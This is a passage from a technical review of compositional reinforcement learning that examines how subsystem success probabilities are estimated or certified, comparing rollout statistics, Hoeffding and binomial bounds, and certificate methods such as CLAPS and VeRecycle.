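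As the number of rollouts from randomly drawn entry states grows, the fraction that succeed approaches the average success probability over those states. The theorem uses the minimum, which is lower than the average unless every entry state has the same success probability. For example, the subsystem that averaged 0.9 had a success probability of only 0.8 from state B. More rollouts reduce the sampling error but not the gap between the average and the minimum, and any such gap makes the subsystem look more reliable than it is from its worst entry state.

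Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives "only rough estimates", particularly for the rolling ball, where each subtask has infinitely many entry states. They respond that the estimates were good enough for deciding what to train and which route to take. The results support this. The model's predictions stayed close to the measured success of the whole system, which would be unlikely if the averages were badly wrong for the entry states where the agent usually arrived. But a small region of bad entry states could have little effect on either the predicted or the measured success, and the theorem's condition also applies to those states.

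In the 2022 paper, Neary and colleagues also suggest using Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, to get a high-confidence range for σ̄_c. They left this out of the 2023 extension and gave no such range in either paper. Applying the inequality to the pooled rollouts would give a range for the average, but a range for the minimum requires a separate count for each entry state.

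For the grid labyrinth, Neary and colleagues could have avoided statistics altogether. They set the transition probabilities themselves, and a trained policy gives a probability for each action in each state. A computer can then work backwards from the exit, one time step at a time:

```
v_0(s)    =  1 if s is an exit state, otherwise 0
v_k+1(s)  =  1 if s is an exit state
             0 if s is lava
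             Σ_a π(s,a) · Σ_s' P(s,a,s') · v_k(s')   otherwise
```

After T_c rounds, v(s) is exactly σ_c(s), and its smallest value over the entry states is σ̄_c. With 1,600 states, this takes very little computing, but Topcu and co-authors do not report doing it. The method does not directly apply to the rolling ball, which has infinitely many states, or to environments with unknown dynamics, which the framework is mainly meant for.

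### What 300 rollouts can establish

The calculations here illustrate how much 300 rollouts could certify if all entry states were equally good. They do not come from the papers.

Suppose each of the five subsystems on the detour succeeded in all 300 of its rollouts. A subsystem with true success probability p does this with probability p³⁰⁰, which is 1% when p is about 0.985. A subsystem with a lower p would do so less than 1% of the time, so 0.985 is a lower bound on p at 99% confidence. All five bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence, because the chance that at least one is wrong is at most five times 1%. Their product is about 0.926, which is below the target of 0.95 even though every rollout succeeded.

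Hoeffding's inequality gives a much weaker result. At 99% confidence, it subtracts √(ln 100 / 600), or 0.088, from the observed success rate, whatever that rate is. The margin is reasonable for a rate near one half but far too wide for one near 1.

The loop also doesn't require a subsystem to succeed in every trial run. The detour requires a success rate of 0.990 from each subsystem, and 297 successes in 300 runs are enough.

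| Successes of each subsystem | Method | Lower bound for each | Five in series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 300 | exact binomial | 0.985 | 0.926 |
| 300 of 300 | Hoeffding | 0.912 | 0.63 |
| 297 of 300 | exact binomial | 0.967 | 0.85 |
| 297 of 300 | Hoeffding | 0.902 | 0.60 |

Testing the assembled system 300 times without a failure would certify a success probability of at least 0.990 at 95% confidence. Testing each of the five subsystems 300 times without a failure certifies the same figure for the route, with roughly the same amount of simulation, if the tester combines the evidence before calculating the bound. The chance that all 1,500 subsystem rollouts succeed is the product of the five success probabilities, raised to the power 300. If that product were below 0.990, a record with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. Much of the apparent advantage of testing the assembled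 system comes from calculating a separate bound for each subsystem and then multiplying the five bounds.

A test of the whole system covers one task, while rollouts of a subsystem count towards every later task that uses it, as in the labyrinths that reused trained rooms. Subsystem rollouts also show which subsystem is failing, so that training can concentrate on it.

Neither kind of test will usually certify a system that has only just reached its target. If the whole system succeeds in 285 of 300 runs, exactly 95%, the lower bound on its success probability at 95% confidence is about 0.92. A designer who needs to certify 0.95 should train towards a higher probability, say 0.97, and run more tests. A system that succeeded in 388 of 400 runs, exactly 97%, would pass.

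The loop's stopping rule introduces another bias, because the loop can keep training and testing a subsystem until a lucky estimate passes, and then keep that estimate. Suppose a subsystem's true success probability has levelled off at 0.98, and it needs at least 297 successes in 300 rollouts to pass. It has about a 15% chance of passing any one test and about a 55% chance of passing at least one of five. If all five subsystems got through in this way, the model would predict a success probability of at least 0.95 for a system whose true value was 0.98⁵, or about 0.90. A fresh set of rollouts, run after training has ended and not used to decide when to stop, would remove the bias.

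In the main experiments, the separate measurements of the whole system would probably have exposed an error of that size. A designer who relies on the model's prediction for a new task has no such check. Neary and colleagues write that after they trained the one new subsystem needed for the second labyrinth, the system "is guaranteed to meet its overall task specification". The guarantee rests on estimated success rates, so "predicted" would be more accurate. When they ran the system, the prediction held.

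### Had subsystem 4 reached its limit?

The caps raise a similar problem. Neary and colleagues attribute subsystem 4's cap of 0.88 to the 10% chance that an action goes wrong, and say the subsystem could not have reached the required 0.97 no matter how long it trained. But training stopped when the budget ran out, so the experiment does not show what further training would have achieved.

However, subsystem 4 later reached a success rate of 0.94 in the same room with camera images. With 300 rollouts, the margin of error is about 0.04 for the earlier 0.88 and 0.03 for the 0.94, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. The images can't have made the room easier to cross either, because an agent that knows its exact position can do at least as well as one that has to work from a picture of its surroundings. The room therefore allows a success rate of around 0.94 or more, and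 0.88 was the limit of one training run. The wide differences between random seeds also suggest that this limit depends heavily on luck.

The lava route might still have failed. In the camera experiment, the other three subsystems on that route had a combined success rate of about 0.97, so subsystem 4 would have needed about 0.98. The backward calculation could show whether any policy can achieve that in the grid, because replacing the weighted sum over actions with a maximum gives the best possible success probability for the room.

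The guarantee still holds if a cap is too low. In the labyrinth, a low cap could at worst have led to some unnecessary training on the detour. But if there had been no detour, the loop would have ended by reporting that the problem had no solution, and the designer might have concluded that the task was impossible when the training run had just gone badly. Training a subsystem from several random seeds before capping it would reduce this risk.

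### Limits built into the framework

Because the designer supplies the subtasks, a poor division can make a feasible task look infeasible. The guarantee is also more pessimistic than it has to be, because the model uses a single number for all entry states and rules out second tries. Suppose a subsystem succeeds 90% of the time, and each failure is a harmless timeout that leaves the agent back at an entry state. A second attempt would raise the success rate to 99%, but the model would still use 0.90. The designer could recover some of this loss by lengthening the time limit.

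The guarantee covers the finished system but not its training. While learning, the agent can run into the lava as it explores. Training of this kind belongs in a simulator, and the measured probabilities then apply to the simulator. A policy that had worked in simulation failed on the Warthog robot when the robot turned on loose gravel. The other evidence comes from a few labyrinths with at most twelve subsystems, all small enough to run on a laptop.

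### Proving the bound for each subtask

Other researchers have tried to replace rollouts with proofs. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, present a method called CLAPS, which trains a second neural network alongside each policy. This network computes a certificate, a function V that assigns a number to every state and satisfies four conditions:

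```
V(x) ≥ 0   everywhere
V(x) ≤ 1   at every starting state
V(x) ≥ λ   at every unsafe state, for some λ > 1
V falls on average by at least a fixed amount at each step
    (outside the target, wherever V(x) ≤ λ)
```

V starts at 1 or less, never becomes negative and falls on average, so it reaches λ with probability at most 1/λ. If V stays below λ, the agent ends up in the target, because V can't keep falling for ever. The agent therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. Žikelić and colleagues also prove a tighter bound, based on the minimum number of steps the agent would need to reach an unsafe state. In their example with λ = 100, this raises the guarantee from 0.99 to 0.9987.

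The bound holds from every starting state and has no sampling error, which is what Theorem 1 requires of p_c. One adjustment would be necessary, because the certificate puts no time limit on reaching the target. However, the method needs a known formula for the system's motion and a known distribution for the random disturbances, whereas Neary and colleagues need only a simulator.

Žikelić and colleagues tested CLAPS on a point moving through nine rooms with random noise. The procedure found no guarantee for a single policy covering the whole task. After they divided the task, it certified nine subtasks, with bounds from 57.7% to 75.1%. The final route used three of these subtasks, with bounds of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, and the guarantee for the whole task was the product of those bounds, 33.0%.

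That is far below 0.95, but it is a proven minimum, and the true success rate may be much higher. In the trajectories that Žikelić and colleagues plotted, the agent never entered an unsafe area. The choice of subtasks also mattered in their experiment. They could not verify the simplest division, through the bottom right room, and they take this as an argument against dividing tasks by hand.

Žikelić and colleagues list the 2022 framework among methods that "usually lack a formal guarantee" of meeting the specification. This is fair to the trained labyrinth systems, whose success rates are estimates, but less fair to Theorem 1, which is a formal guarantee for anyone who can establish its premise. They also explain that statistical testing is an option when a finite run can show whether the agent has succeeded. The time limit on each subsystem ensures this in Neary and colleagues' framework.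 CLAPS has no such limit, so a run that has not yet reached the target may still do so.

### Learning a model that can be checked

In their 2024 paper, Delgrange and colleagues don't assume that the dynamics are known. For each direction in which an agent can leave a room, they train a policy together with a small model of the room, then use the model to calculate the chance of success. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that it holds within a chosen margin of error at a chosen level of confidence.

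It depends on the transition loss L, which measures how far the small model's predictions of the next state differ from what happens in the room. L is 0 for a perfect model and can be at most 1. By their formula, about 15,000 simulated steps are enough to bound L to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, however large the room is. On average over the states the agent visits, the error in the calculated value is then at most

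```
γ · L / (1 − γ)
```

where γ is the discount factor for each step. In the experiments γ was 0.99 and L was between 0.48 and 0.78. Even with the smallest of these losses, the formula allows an error of about 48. The values themselves lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is correct but says nothing. An error of at most 0.05 would require L to be about 0.0005, roughly a thousand times smaller.

The task, with moving adversaries in rooms of 20 by 20 cells, was much harder than the labyrinth. A single policy trained on the whole task did not learn to reach the goal. In a grid of nine rooms, the divided system succeeded in 55% of 30 rollouts when the agent had one life and in 70% when it had three. With 49 rooms, the success rate was 3%. Delgrange and colleagues describe the predicted values as close to the observed ones, but for nine rooms and three lives, the model predicted a discounted value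 of 0.43 and they measured 0.01.

They also analyse a problem with Neary and colleagues' estimates. During training, the agent's starting positions in each room follow a distribution specific to that room. Once a planner connects the rooms, the agent's entry positions depend on the earlier policies, so an average measured in training may be wrong. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the two averages are still related if training covers all the entry positions that occur later. However, their bound contains the largest ratio between the two distributions, raised to the power of the number of states. With 1,000 states, a ratio of 1.01 gives a factor of about 21,000. A minimum over entry states avoids this problem because it holds for any distribution over them, which is a good reason to measure it.

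### When the environment changes

A guarantee for a subsystem may no longer hold if something in its room changes. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, show how to keep part of a certificate in that case. They assume that the designer knows where the change is but not what it does. If the original guarantee was ρ and the lowest value of the certificate in the changed region is m, with m at least 1, the guarantee that remains is

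```
min( ρ , 1 − 1/m )
```

In an example from Lutz and colleagues, a robot moves between two rooms of a warehouse with a certified probability of 0.88, and then an obstacle appears in another room nearby. The lowest certificate value in that room is about 3.3, so the guarantee falls to 0.70, whatever the obstacle does to a robot that enters the room. If the lowest value were below 1, no guarantee would remain. The calculation requires no new training, and they report that it takes about a thousandth of the computation needed to certify the system again. They list the 2023 extension among the compositional approaches that scale better and that their method could support, since a planner can route around subtasks whose guarantees have dropped.

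Neary and colleagues have no certificates to recycle, but a designer could apply the same idea to their rollouts. If the simulator records each rollout's path, the designer can count every path that enters the changed region as a failure. The share of rollouts that still count as successes is a cautious estimate for the new environment, because paths that avoid the region are as likely as before. Before anyone rebuilt the simulator, this would have shown which subtasks were unaffected by the barricade in front of the Warthog.
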